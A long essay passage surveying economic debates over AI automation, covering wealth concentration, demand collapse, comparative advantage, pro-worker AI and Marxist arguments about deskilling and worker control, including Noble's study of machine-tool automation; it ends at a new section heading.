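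Trammell and Patel make the strongest version of this argument. In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers, but will be right once AI and robots can replace them. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year, but one reinvests 80% of its income and the other 50%. The first family is four times as rich as the second after fifty years, and seventeen times as rich after a century. Under full automation, rising wages and falling returns would no longer narrow the gap.

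Better returns for the rich would widen inequality further. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers can't buy their shares directly. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, because poor countries' room for improvement lies in using labour better, and automation would make labour matter less. Their main remedy is a steep, progressive and global tax on capital.

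The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. It would do so only if capital grew forever, which requires the return on one more machine to always cover depreciation and the reward savers want for waiting. Faster AI progress raises this required return because it makes existing chips obsolete sooner. He suggests 30% a year for depreciation and 3% for waiting.

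The labour share formula can test this. Suppose the elasticity is 1.5 and a unit of capital costs a unit of output. The yearly return on an extra machine then falls as machines multiply, but never below a^3. When a is 0.4, this minimum is 6%, below Albrecht's hurdle of 33%, and investment stops once labour's share has fallen from 60% to 56%. When a is 0.8, the minimum is 51%, so investment never stops and labour's share tends to zero. Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone isn't enough to produce this outcome, but he calls it a knife-edge, and in this example it follows from any a above about 0.69. His better point is that a shortage of land or energy, which the formula doesn't include, could still push returns below the hurdle.

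Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers, because savers who earn lower returns will save less, firms will have fewer machines, and wages will fall. This objection is serious while wages make up most of national income, but matters much less once they are 10% of it. A tax that cut wages by a fifth would then cost workers 2% of national income, and the government could easily pay them more than that out of the revenue. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth and still support it.

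The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks both sides are discussing the wrong danger. Trammell and Patel describe AI that can outperform everyone at everything, yet people still own and control it and respect each other's claims to whole galaxies. If the law let AI systems own property, they would get the best returns and end up with most of the capital. If people did stay in control, Mowshowitz doesn't see why extreme inequality would be so bad, as long as everyone was rich and the wealth didn't turn into political power. He expects a very small tax would keep everyone comfortable. His objection is strong against predictions about who will own galaxies, but weaker against the more modest claim that inequality will grow in the decades when AI does most work and human law still applies.

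### Would the economy collapse for lack of buyers?

Many people think mass automation would eliminate the demand it depends on. Jacobin's *We Need to Move Beyond Robot Doomerism* gives the usual argument that if nobody works, nobody gets paid, and then nobody buys what the robots make. The economist Laurence Kotlikoff raises the same worry in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* as an objection to Say's law, the doctrine that supply creates its own demand.

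Some of the doctrine follows from bookkeeping. When a firm sells something for £100, the whole £100 becomes somebody's income, whether as wages, profits or payments to suppliers. Automation changes who gets the money. Total demand falls only if the new recipients neither spend nor invest it, and owners do spend a smaller share of their income than workers do.

In an economy with an output of 100, workers might get 60 and owners 40. Workers spend 95% of their income and owners spend 50%, so consumption is 77 and firms sell the other 23 to each other as new machines and buildings. If automation then moves 40 from workers to owners, consumption falls to 59, and the economy can sell everything it makes only if investment rises from 23 to 41. Output doesn't fall if firms want to invest that much, perhaps because they are building robots and data centres. If they want to invest only 25, they can't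 sell all their output and start to cut production. Incomes then fall, which reduces spending again, and output settles at about 61 unless prices or interest rates adjust or the government intervenes.

In *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think* (2013), Martin Ford argued that business spending could not fill the gap. He said that only individuals and governments create final demand, because businesses buy things in order to produce something else. National accounts do exclude the flour a bakery buys from final demand, but they include its oven, along with robots and data centres. Ford's argument is stronger in the long run. Firms invest because they expect to sell what they produce, and if consumption stagnated they might run out of reasons to do so. But owners could also come to want more themselves, such as rockets and longer lives, and the economy could keep expanding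 to supply those.

He also ruled out government as a lasting source of demand. But a government can tax the owners every year and pay the money to people without work. In the example, each pound it moved this way would add 45p to consumption.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes how the collapse could happen. Income would move from workers who still want more things to owners who already have all they want and so spend little of it. This could cause a lasting slump only if investment also stayed weak and neither the central bank nor the government could do enough about it. A sudden wave of layoffs would be more dangerous than a slow one, because people cut their spending as soon as they lose their pay, while a new factory takes years to plan and build.

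Firms might replace workers even if doing so reduced their own sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why with a model of competing firms. Suppose ten firms share the same customers, and replacing one worker saves a firm £20,000 a year. The dismissed worker spends £24,000 a year less, spread evenly over the ten firms. The firm loses only £2,400 in sales, so the dismissal pays. But if all ten firms do the same, each saves £20,000 and loses £24,000. An agreement to stop wouldn't last, because each firm would gain by breaking it. The paper proposes a tax on automation equal to the loss that each firm imposes on the others. My example assumes that nobody else spends the £20,000 each firm saves. If the owners spent it at the same ten firms, most of the lost sales would come back.

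Most models of near-full automation can't be used to judge whether a collapse is likely, because they assume it won't happen. Wossnig, for instance, sets output at its full potential and lets investment absorb whatever people save. The models are more useful for showing that workers can lose without any shortage of buyers. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026), prices adjust until everything sells, but household consumption still falls in a scenario where automation hits low-skilled workers hard, makes old equipment obsolete and benefits few owners. Consumption rises in a scenario where productivity is higher, less equipment becomes obsolete and ownership is broader. Bayraktar's rough comparison with American data places the United States near the boundary between the two scenarios, though he chose several of the most important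 numbers himself.

Owners who can sell to each other and invest the rest don't need everyone else to have money in order to stay rich. The lack-of-buyers argument would be reassuring if it were right, because owners would then have to make sure everyone else had money. Without that need, the economy could keep growing while it made less and less for people who used to live on wages.

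## The case that most people will gain

Workers have grown richer through two centuries of automation. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, puts the median American's earnings about 50% higher in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. Sanders's staff found that the average worker's weekly pay fell over roughly the same period, but income per person can rise faster than weekly pay when more people take jobs. Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree mainly about what protected workers in the past and whether it will continue to protect them.

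### New tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo weigh the displacement of workers by machines against two effects that raise demand for workers. Higher productivity leaves people with more money to spend on whatever workers still do, and new tasks create jobs if people are better suited to them than machines are.

The productivity effect can be weak. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that automation brings gains only where machines are significantly cheaper or better than people. Replacing a £30,000 clerk with a £29,000 machine removes a job but frees only £1,000 to pay for work elsewhere.

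New tasks have done more to sustain demand for workers. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. It also points out that rich countries have automated far more than poor ones, yet pay workers a larger share of income (60.5% in North America in 2020, against 43.4% in North Africa). If automation alone determined workers' share of income, that share should be lower in rich countries.

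But Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the three decades after 1987, automation displaced American workers faster than before, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks appeared more slowly and productivity growth weakened. Acemoglu and colleagues also report that between 1940 and 1980, new specialities were spread across occupations in much the same way as existing jobs. After 1980, automation mostly hit factory and office workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree.

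AI could further weaken the protection that new tasks give workers by learning those tasks soon after they appear. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and automation already threatens many of them. If 1% of workers move into newly invented tasks every year and machines take 40 years to learn each task, 40% of the workforce will eventually be doing such work. If machines take five years, only 5% will. New tasks can therefore stop protecting people even if they appear as often as ever.

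### Bottlenecks

The economist Charles Jones thinks one weak part can hold back much of the economy, just as a failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 although almost everything else worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Output depends on the slow steps, so the people who do them become more valuable.

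In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, each unit of output takes one hour of design and one hour of building, and everyone can do either. The table shows what happens each hour when 900 machines can design as fast as a person, and then when they can also build.

| | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 900 machines that can only design | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
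| 900 machines that can design and build | 500 | 0.5 | 10% |

When the machines can only design, all 100 people build. There is more design capacity than anyone can use, so competition drives the machines' rent to zero and the workers collect all the gains. Once the machines can build too, output rises to 500, but each worker competes with a machine and the wage halves. This returns it to its original level but not below it, in line with Restrepo's result on average wages. Workers in this example do best when automation is extensive but incomplete.

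The example also assumes that designers can become builders. *Why I'm worried about job loss* raises a similar objection about office work, arguing that people will keep working profitably alongside AI only if most of them have strategic knowledge that AI lacks.

The length of the middle stage matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines' productivity at the tasks they do has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, but they still expect the remaining human tasks to hold growth back for decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their projections that AI will raise output by 4% by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. AI researchers who expect much larger effects within years mostly doubt that bottlenecks are so serious.

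An optimist can't fully rely on both bottlenecks and abundance, because the human tasks that keep wages high in the middle row also keep output at 100 instead of 500.

### Comparative advantage

Smith argues that people could still have work even if AI were better than them at everything. Computing power used for one task can't be used for another at the same time, so the owners of AI should use it where they gain the most and leave other work to people.

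Suppose an AI system can do 10 medical consultations or 20 circuit designs in an hour, while a person can do 2 consultations or 1 design. In the time each takes to do one consultation, the AI could complete two designs but the person only half of one, so the person has a comparative advantage in consultations. With 100 hours of human work and 10 hours of AI time, society gets 200 consultations and 200 designs if people see the patients and AI designs the circuits, but only 100 of each if they swap.

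While AI produces only designs, a consultation sells for between half a design and two designs, and the doctor earns between one and four designs an hour. But Restrepo points out that this division of labour won't last if the economy needs both goods to grow. AI would produce ever more designs while the number of consultations stayed the same, so the AI's owner would gain by moving some of it into medicine. A consultation would then sell for two designs, because AI could make two designs in the time it takes to do one consultation. The doctor would earn four designs an hour and the AI's owner 20.

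The doctor can earn at most four designs an hour, and more AI doesn't lower that limit. But even with a comparative advantage, she could earn too little to live on if she needs something that AI also uses and can't make plentiful. For example, if a data centre could earn five designs an hour from the land and energy she needs to live, its owner could outbid her for them.

Smith gives the example of horses, which kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived. People found more profitable uses for the urban land and human time that horses required, and the horse population collapsed. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

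Smith thinks people are safer if AI is limited by something that doesn't also limit them. Computer chips might be that limit, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. If the limit is energy and land instead, he wants governments to stop data centres from taking too much of them. He also worries that comparative advantage could shift faster than people can retrain. If AI doctors were cheaper than human ones for a decade, medical schools might decline, and society might then need human doctors again.

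### Work that people want from people

Chess programs are cheaper and much better than the best human players, but *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that professional players still have jobs. People may likewise keep paying for human athletes, musicians, companions and waiters.

Workers could gain a lot from demand for services that only people can provide. If everyone spent a fifth of their income on such services, and the services needed no machinery, workers would get a fifth of national income however capable machines became. In an economy ten times the size of today's, that would be more than three times today's total wages, assuming workers now get 60% of national income.

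Restrepo doubts that people will insist on a human when the machine is much better. He asks whether parents would refuse a superhuman AI doctor for their sick child because it lacked the human touch. In his model, the human touch only increases the computing power needed to replace a person, so the cost of that power still caps the person's pay. This seems right for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. It is less convincing for chess, because the audience wants to watch people play, and more computing power can't provide that.

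It is harder to say how many people such work could employ. Audiences for chess and music concentrate on the best performers, so care and hospitality would have to provide most of the jobs. Demand for human workers could survive on a much smaller scale, just as people still keep horses for pleasure but far fewer than they once kept for work.

### Higher wages from a smaller share

The average hourly wage is labour's share of income multiplied by output per hour. If automation cuts the share from 60% to 50% but raises output from £50 to £70 an hour, the wage rises from £30 to £35. If output rises only to £55, the wage falls to £27.50. The wage may therefore be highest at some labour share between zero and 100%.

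In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that this wage-maximising share depends only on the amount of capital per unit of labour, provided the economy is competitive and has constant returns to scale (doubling capital and labour doubles output). Using data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other rich countries from the mid-1990s, they estimate that labour's share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve. In the United States, a 1% fall in the share, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth since 1954 to the falling share.

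The proof is sound, but the estimates have a weakness. Autor and Kausik hold total factor productivity fixed while the labour share changes, and what this means depends on the units. Their estimate of the American elasticity of substitution is 0.92. At exactly 1, their formula becomes:

Wage = A × s × k^(1 − s)

The wage is highest when the labour share equals 1/ln k, where k is capital per unit of labour. If an economy has $180 of capital per hour of work, the best labour share is 19%. The same economy has $3 of capital per minute of work, which makes the best share 91%. A country where workers get 60% would therefore be far above or far below the best share, depending on whether we count hours or minutes. This makes the claim that labour's share is too high in all twelve countries much weaker than it looks.

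Wages can plausibly rise while labour's share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models the addition of AI without changing the formula for output. In this model, 10% more AI raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, while labour's share falls by about 1%.

Autor and Kausik warn that a higher average wage can hide losses in some sectors, and that a lower labour share makes income and wealth more unequal because few people own much capital. They also exclude the possibility that firms are using market power to take a larger share. If firms were doing so, workers would lose income without the rise in output that is supposed to compensate them.

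### Abundance without jobs

Cheap goods might make people better off even if they lost their jobs. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that mass automation would make society much richer per person, and that people's lives have generally improved as wealth has grown. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts expects AI to make the basics of life free, so that nobody would need to work.

Falling prices help people who have money to spend. A pensioner whose income stays the same gains a great deal, but a dismissed clerk with no income or savings can't buy anything until the price reaches zero. Some prices may also rise. A household that spends £12,000 a year on rent and £12,000 on everything else would save £10,800 if AI cut the cost of everything else by 90%. But if its rent also doubled because richer people wanted to live in the area, it would need £1,200 a year more than before.

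Abundance makes it cheaper to support people without jobs. If the economy grew tenfold, a tax of 5% of national income would raise an amount equal to half of today's national income. Second Thoughts accepts that policy could then provide for everyone, but says this would depend on political choices, not comparative advantage. The abundance argument therefore assumes that a government will keep taxing the owners after it no longer needs most people's work, and the political case is that this is doubtful.

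### Steering AI towards assisting workers

Acemoglu takes a middle position. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026), he argues that AI need not increase inequality as earlier digital technology did, provided developers shift from excessive automation to what he calls pro-worker AI. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), he said that automation can raise or lower wages, and that workers prosper when the creation of new tasks keeps pace with it. He said that Japanese and South Korean carmakers, unlike American ones, created many new tasks when they brought in robots.

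Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the choice with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 in the United States. The first guides untrained people through repairs, which lowers mechanics' pay even if airlines hire more mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, which makes their skills more useful but also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut. They classify only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker.

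One argument for optimism is that AI's mistakes make it better suited to assisting experts than replacing them. A system that replaces an expert has to be nearly flawless, but a doctor can benefit from an imperfect tool. This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Its proponents' real examples include a Schneider Electric tool that reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but they have no data on its effect on wages.

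In *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects that the definition of pro-worker AI requires a technology to both spread expertise and make it more valuable, although expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. By that standard, even universal education isn't clearly pro-worker, since it lowered the premium for being able to read. He also complains that the proposed policies have no obvious connection to a market failure.

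Acemoglu and colleagues do describe a specific market failure, so the complaint about market failure is too harsh. Suppose a firm pays £40,000 to a worker who could earn £30,000 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for £35,000. The firm saves £5,000 by buying the machine. But society spends £35,000 to free a worker who will produce only £30,000 of output elsewhere, so total income falls by £5,000. Firms that want to avoid paying workers above the going rate can therefore automate more than is efficient.

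Gans is right that many of the nine proposals don't target this problem. The most relevant would tax labour and equipment more equally. Others would strengthen competition between AI companies, give workers a voice and protect their expertise from unpaid copying. Government could also use its buying power. For example, public insurance, which pays for 43% of American health spending, could favour tools that help nurses do more. Acemoglu does not want a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker. He mainly hopes to change what technology companies aim for, which seems optimistic while their customers want to cut wage bills.

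Steering also works only while people have something to add. Acemoglu has raised his estimate of AI's effect on productivity a little since 2024 and still expects adoption to be fairly slow. He, Autor and Johnson doubt that AI will soon be able to do everything people do, but acknowledge that firms which expect this within a few years have little reason to invest in assistants. Assistants might even help AI replace workers sooner. The three economists imagine a tool for mechanics that learns from a vast set of cases handled by experienced technicians, and a developer could use the same records to train a system that needs no technician.

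## The left-wing case that the danger is lost control over work

Sanders and the optimists mostly argue about how many jobs will survive. Another group of left-wing critics, most of them Marxists, expect the jobs to survive but worry about what they will be like. They think employers will use AI, as they used earlier machines, to make skilled workers cheaper and easier to command. The critics' main concern is worker control, which is workers' power to decide, alone or jointly with their employer, whether and how their workplace uses a technology.

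### Machines against strikes

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx called machinery "the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes". He thought one could write a whole history of inventions since 1830 that served only to arm employers against revolt. One of his examples was the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that Lancashire cotton employers wanted because their skilled spinners kept striking.

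Machines also helped employers indirectly by adding displaced workers to what Marx called the reserve army of labour, the unemployed people whom an employer can hire in place of anyone who asks for more. A spinner who knows that ten people want her job will hesitate to strike for higher pay.

This mechanism differs from the loss of bargaining power in premise 6. Sanders fears that employers will stop needing workers. Marx's reserve army of the unemployed holds wages down only while employers still need workers, because unemployed spinners can push down wages only at a mill that still employs spinners. The mechanism therefore applies to an only partly automated economy, where employers gain most when almost anyone can do the remaining tasks.

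### Braverman and deskilling

Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers deliberately redesign work so that it needs less skill and workers have less bargaining power. This deskilling doesn't require a machine. Braverman took the basic principle from Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century computing pioneer, who noticed that dividing up a job lets an employer buy only as much skill as each part needs.

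Suppose a repair takes eight hours. Two of them need a craftsman, who earns £30 an hour, and anyone could do the other six for £12 an hour. If the craftsman does the whole repair, it costs £240. If he does only the skilled part and a labourer does the rest, it costs £132. The employer saves 45% without producing anything more, and needs craftsmen for only a quarter as many hours.

Braverman thought the American engineer Frederick Taylor had turned managers' control over work into a system in the early twentieth century. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) summarises the three steps Braverman found in Taylor's writings. Managers first gather the knowledge that workers carry in their heads. They then move the planning to an office, and finally use their monopoly of that knowledge to dictate each step of the work.

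Deskilling is a poor description of the workforce as a whole. Adler (2004), who also draws on Marx, points out in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production* that factory operatives and labourers fell from 26% of American workers in 1900 to 12% in 2000, while professional and technical workers rose from 4% to 16%. The share of 17-year-olds who had finished high school rose from 6% to over 80%, and employers still paid more for educated workers, which suggests employers needed their skills.

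Braverman anticipated this kind of evidence, arguing that official statisticians overlook what farmers know and classify factory operatives as semi-skilled merely because they work with machines. Adler sees some truth in this, but almost every study that used an independent measure of skill found a modest rise.

The narrower claim that employers simplify many existing jobs still stands, because average skill can rise anyway as people move into more skilled occupations. Adler accepts that Taylor's methods took some autonomy from craft workers, but he thinks workers as a whole gained a lot in return, including higher wages, fewer accidents and less arbitrary treatment by foremen.

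### Two ways to automate a lathe

In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) studied a case where industry had two ways to automate the same work. Machinists traditionally cut metal parts on machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, by guiding the cutter with cranks and levers and relying on their eyes, ears and hands. After the Second World War, engineers wanted to automate this work for small batches, so they needed to store the cutter's movements on a tape that could be changed for each part. They could build controls to read the tape fairly easily, but getting a machinist's skill onto it was much harder.

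General Electric, the smaller company Gisholt and a few others developed a system known as record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part while the system recorded the machine's movements on tape, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. The skill still came from the machinist, and a small workshop could have used the system without programmers or computers.

With numerical control, programmers turned the engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the cutter's path, and then into coded instructions on a tape. In theory the machinist only had to load the metal and press start. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated the first machine in 1952. The military spent at least $62 million on the technology by 1959. The Air Force also agreed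 to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories. General Electric never really marketed record-playback, and a major maker of numerical control machines bought Gisholt and shelved Gisholt's version.

Noble gives several practical reasons for this outcome. The Air Force wanted complex parts that required the machine to move along four or five axes, which record-playback couldn't do. Numerical control was also expected to save more on templates and labour, and it came with subsidies.

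But Noble argues that management's wish for control mattered too. Machinists had led the biggest strike in General Electric's history in 1946, and the company's engineers secretly began their automation project soon afterwards. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback asked instead for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A consulting engineer who had a leading part in both systems told Noble that under numerical control, "control over the process is placed firmly in the hands of management", and saw no reason why management shouldn't have it.

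Management got less control than it had hoped. Castings varied, tools wore down and programs contained errors, so companies that had put unskilled people on the machines soon found they needed skilled ones. Operators often turned the speed dial down to 70 or 80% of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130%. Others locked the dials, but operators needed to adjust them to produce usable parts.

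Noble's best evidence is a comparison of two factories that made similar products with the same types of computerised machine. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, management did not let operators edit programs and often locked the controls. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely changed the programs to make the work safer, faster or more convenient. The difference can't have come from the machines, but the Kongsberg workers had a powerful union that had negotiated a say over new technology. Lynn's policy even worked against the company, because a programming fault on the night shift could stop a machine until morning.

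### Would numerical control have won anyway?

The main objection to Noble is that the practical reasons he gives are enough to explain the choice of numerical control. A machinist can't record a movement that he can't perform. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) reports that the first numerical control machines cut helicopter parts to a precision that even skilled operators couldn't readily achieve. A contractor with no interest in controlling machinists would have had good reason to make the same choice, especially with the Air Force paying.

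The objection is weaker for simpler parts, but later history doesn't support Noble's case much there either. In the late 1960s Japanese firms developed cheaper numerical control machines that suited the country's many small and medium-sized manufacturers. The firms had help from their government but didn't depend on the US Air Force. If record-playback had suited small workshops so well, somebody could have revived it for them.

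The Air Force's role also makes the case unusual. Its contracts covered the contractors' costs and added a profit, so managers had little reason to economise and could follow their own preferences. Any preference for control should therefore be easier to see here, but the case is a poor guide to industries where a firm that chooses the more expensive machine loses customers.

Small workshops could be different from Lynn. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, wrote that he had never seen numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. He called the result "the opposite of deskilling". The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's later book on the subject, replied that Kuttner exaggerated the importance of small firms, since plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines. But he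 too doubted that automation almost inevitably deskills people. In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, Kelley studied American plants of various sizes and found that white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control of the machines.

Historians mostly admired Noble's book. However, one otherwise appreciative reviewer thought he disregarded economic explanations, according to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*. Noble shows convincingly that some managers wanted control and that the same machine could leave workers with much or little of it, but not that numerical control would have lost if managers had not cared about control.

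The machines also displaced people. Boustan and colleagues compared metalworking industries between 1968 and 2007. Where exposure to computerised tools rose by an extra 10 percentage points, employment of production workers fell by about 11% relative to other industries and labour's share of value added fell by 1.6 points, while employment of college graduates rose by about 19%. This looks like Braverman's transfer of planning from the shop floor to the office, but production workers lost jobs as well as control. Other local industries made up for the lost metalworking jobs, and the losses were mainly among non-union workers.

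### Slow growth or fast machines?

In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), Aaron Benanav agrees with automation's critics that the world has too few good jobs, but he mainly blames slow economic growth. Employment grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus that of output per worker. If factory output grows by 6% a year and output per worker by 5%, employment grows by about 1%. If those rates then fall to 1% and 3%, employment shrinks by about 2% a year, and people blame the machines even though productivity is rising more slowly than before.

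Benanav thinks this is what happened to manufacturing. As more countries built factories to serve the same world markets, the industry had too much capacity and firms had less reason to expand. Manufacturing's share of American employment fell from 22% in 1970 to 8% in 2017. Most people can't afford to go without work for long, so he expects weak demand for labour to produce insecure, badly paid work more than mass unemployment.

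Pasquinelli cites Matthew Cole's objection that this kind of explanation replaces technological determinism with economic determinism and neglects class struggle. The arithmetic also can't show what caused output to slow. If automation moves income to owners who spend less of it, automation itself may be part of the cause.

Recent figures give Benanav mixed support. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3% that year, below its 2000–2019 average of 3.7%, which fits his picture of a sluggish world economy. Figures for the United States fit less well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that in the third quarter of 2025, business output outside farming grew at an annual rate of 5.4% and output per hour at 4.9%, while hours worked grew by only 0.5%. Demand for labour was weak despite fast output growth, which is the opposite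 of Benanav's diagnosis. But quarterly figures are erratic, and output per hour was an unremarkable 1.9% higher than a year earlier.

Benanav's argument is still a good reason not to treat today's shortage of good jobs as proof that machines can already do most work.

### AI and the price of skill

Managers have an interest in making their decisions look like technical progress. A vice-president of Ford introduced the word "automation" in 1948. The historian Jason Resnikoff argues in *Labor's End* (2021) that American employers then applied the word to many changes that had little to do with self-running machines, including faster work and ordinary mechanisation. Unions that accepted automation as inevitable bargained over compensation when they could have contested the changes.

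The same suspicion is reasonable when a company attributes layoffs to AI. But even if the layoffs were a manager's decision, the manager may not have had much choice. The owner of the payroll bureau could refuse to rent the AI system, but would then have to compete with rivals that charged £90,000 less.

Hagen Blix, who wrote *Why We Fear AI* (2025) with Ingeborg Glimmer, sees AI as an attack on the wages of skilled workers. On this view, AI doesn't have to match a professional to be useful to an employer. Suppose an agency pays a translator £100 for a text that takes four hours. The agency then uses AI for the first draft and pays the translator £40 to correct it, which takes two and a half hours. The translator's hourly pay falls from £25 to £16. If lower prices bring in 60% more work, the agency still needs as many hours from translators as before. Employment statistics wouldn't change,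 although translators would earn 36% less.

Pasquinelli, a philosopher in Venice, connects the loss of control over work to how AI develops. He argues that employers first divide work into small tasks and measure them, and that engineers then build machines that imitate the result. Babbage, for example, designed his calculating engine by copying a system that divided mathematical work among human calculators. Pasquinelli thinks AI developers do the same on a much larger scale by training models on the recorded work of millions of people, including pieceworkers who label images online. This part of his argument is plausible, but he gives much less evidence for his suggestion that AI is directed at neutralising global protest movements.

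If Pasquinelli is right about the sequence, deskilling and displacement are compatible predictions. A job that an employer has broken into simple, recorded steps is easier to automate later, so workers could lose control over their work first and their jobs afterwards.

The American sociologist Vivek Chibber is less worried about job losses. In *Is AI Coming for Our Jobs?* (February 2026), he made the standard economists' argument that other industries absorb displaced workers, and concluded that the reserve army of the unemployed stays small. His example is bank tellers. Cash machines made banks more profitable, so banks opened more branches, and by his recollection the number of teller jobs rose by 10–15%, although tellers spent more of their time advising customers.

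Marx was more pessimistic than Chibber and expected the reserve army of labour to grow along with society's wealth. Chibber's version fits history better, though displaced farm workers had other tasks to move to. Chibber also said that AI's abilities were levelling off. They have improved rapidly since, so his argument can't rely on that claim.

Chibber disagrees with Noble and says employers care about control only as a means to profit, since otherwise they would buy machines that tightened control without raising productivity. Noble had already answered that some technology raises profits because people produce more per hour, and some because it stops workers from resisting, and that the two can look the same in a company's accounts. A machine that makes £10,000 of extra goods and one that lets the firm cut £10,000 from wages are equally profitable, but only the first makes society richer.

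The disagreement affects what each would do. Chibber would let firms automate and would share the costs through generous unemployment insurance, retraining and shorter hours. He thinks workers would need strong unions to win these. Noble's case suggests that workers should also fight over the design of the machines. This matters for the 2026 dispute over nationalising AI, because a government takeover would not change the design of a system built to command workers.

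### How to tell lost control from lost jobs

The three explanations predict different things about the occupations that use AI most:

| | Displacement | Lost control | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Falls faster than elsewhere | Holds up | No worse than elsewhere |
| Pay of people who stay | Could rise or fall | Falls | Stagnates, as it does elsewhere |
| Say over pace and methods | Could rise or fall | Falls | No particular change |
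| Output per hour | Rises quickly | May rise little | Rises slowly |

Pay and autonomy are therefore the best test of the left-wing critics' view. If employment in these occupations holds up but workers earn less and have less say over their work, the critics are right. Sanders's staff are closer to the truth if employment falls sharply while the remaining workers keep their pay and independence.

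Average pay is a bad measure of lost control over work. An employer that dismisses its junior staff raises the average wage without giving anybody a rise. Displaced workers also compete for the remaining jobs, which could lower pay even where nobody has simplified the work. Researchers would have to follow the same people for several years, record what they earn for the same tasks, and ask who sets their pace and whether they can overrule the software. They would also need to continue the study after the first results because, if Pasquinelli is right, a period of steady employment and shrinking autonomy could come just before the job losses.

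## The left-wing case for owning the machines in common

Some socialists welcome machines that replace human work and object only to who owns them. If robots did most jobs and everyone owned the robots, people who lost their jobs would gain free time and still have an income. These socialists can agree with Sanders that AI will displace workers and that its owners will collect the income, so they propose making everyone an owner.

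### Free time

Marx called machinery a weapon against strikes, but he also wrote more hopefully about it. In the "Fragment on Machines", a passage from his notebooks of 1857 and 1858, he imagined industry relying so heavily on science and machinery that workers only supervise production. Output then depends less on hours of work than on society's accumulated knowledge, which he called the "general intellect". Marx saw a contradiction in capitalists reducing the labour that production needs while their profits still depend on labour. He expected this contradiction to destroy capitalism eventually, and thought the society that followed would measure its wealth in free time.

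Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams turned this hope into a programme in *Inventing the Future* (2015). They wanted the left to stop defending jobs and to demand full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income and an end to the work ethic. The demands support one another. People with a basic income can refuse bad jobs, so employers have to pay more to fill those jobs and have a reason to automate them.

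Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) predicts that solar power, AI, gene editing and even asteroid mining will make energy, labour, medicine and raw materials extremely cheap. Companies can't profit from things that cost almost nothing to make unless they keep them scarce, for example with patents. Bastani therefore wants the public to provide basic services, including housing, transport and health care, for free. The argument works well for software, which anyone can copy, but badly for housing, because machines can't make more land in the middle of a city.

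These books say much less about how the public would acquire AI companies worth trillions of dollars. Sanders has since proposed a way.

### Half of every large AI company

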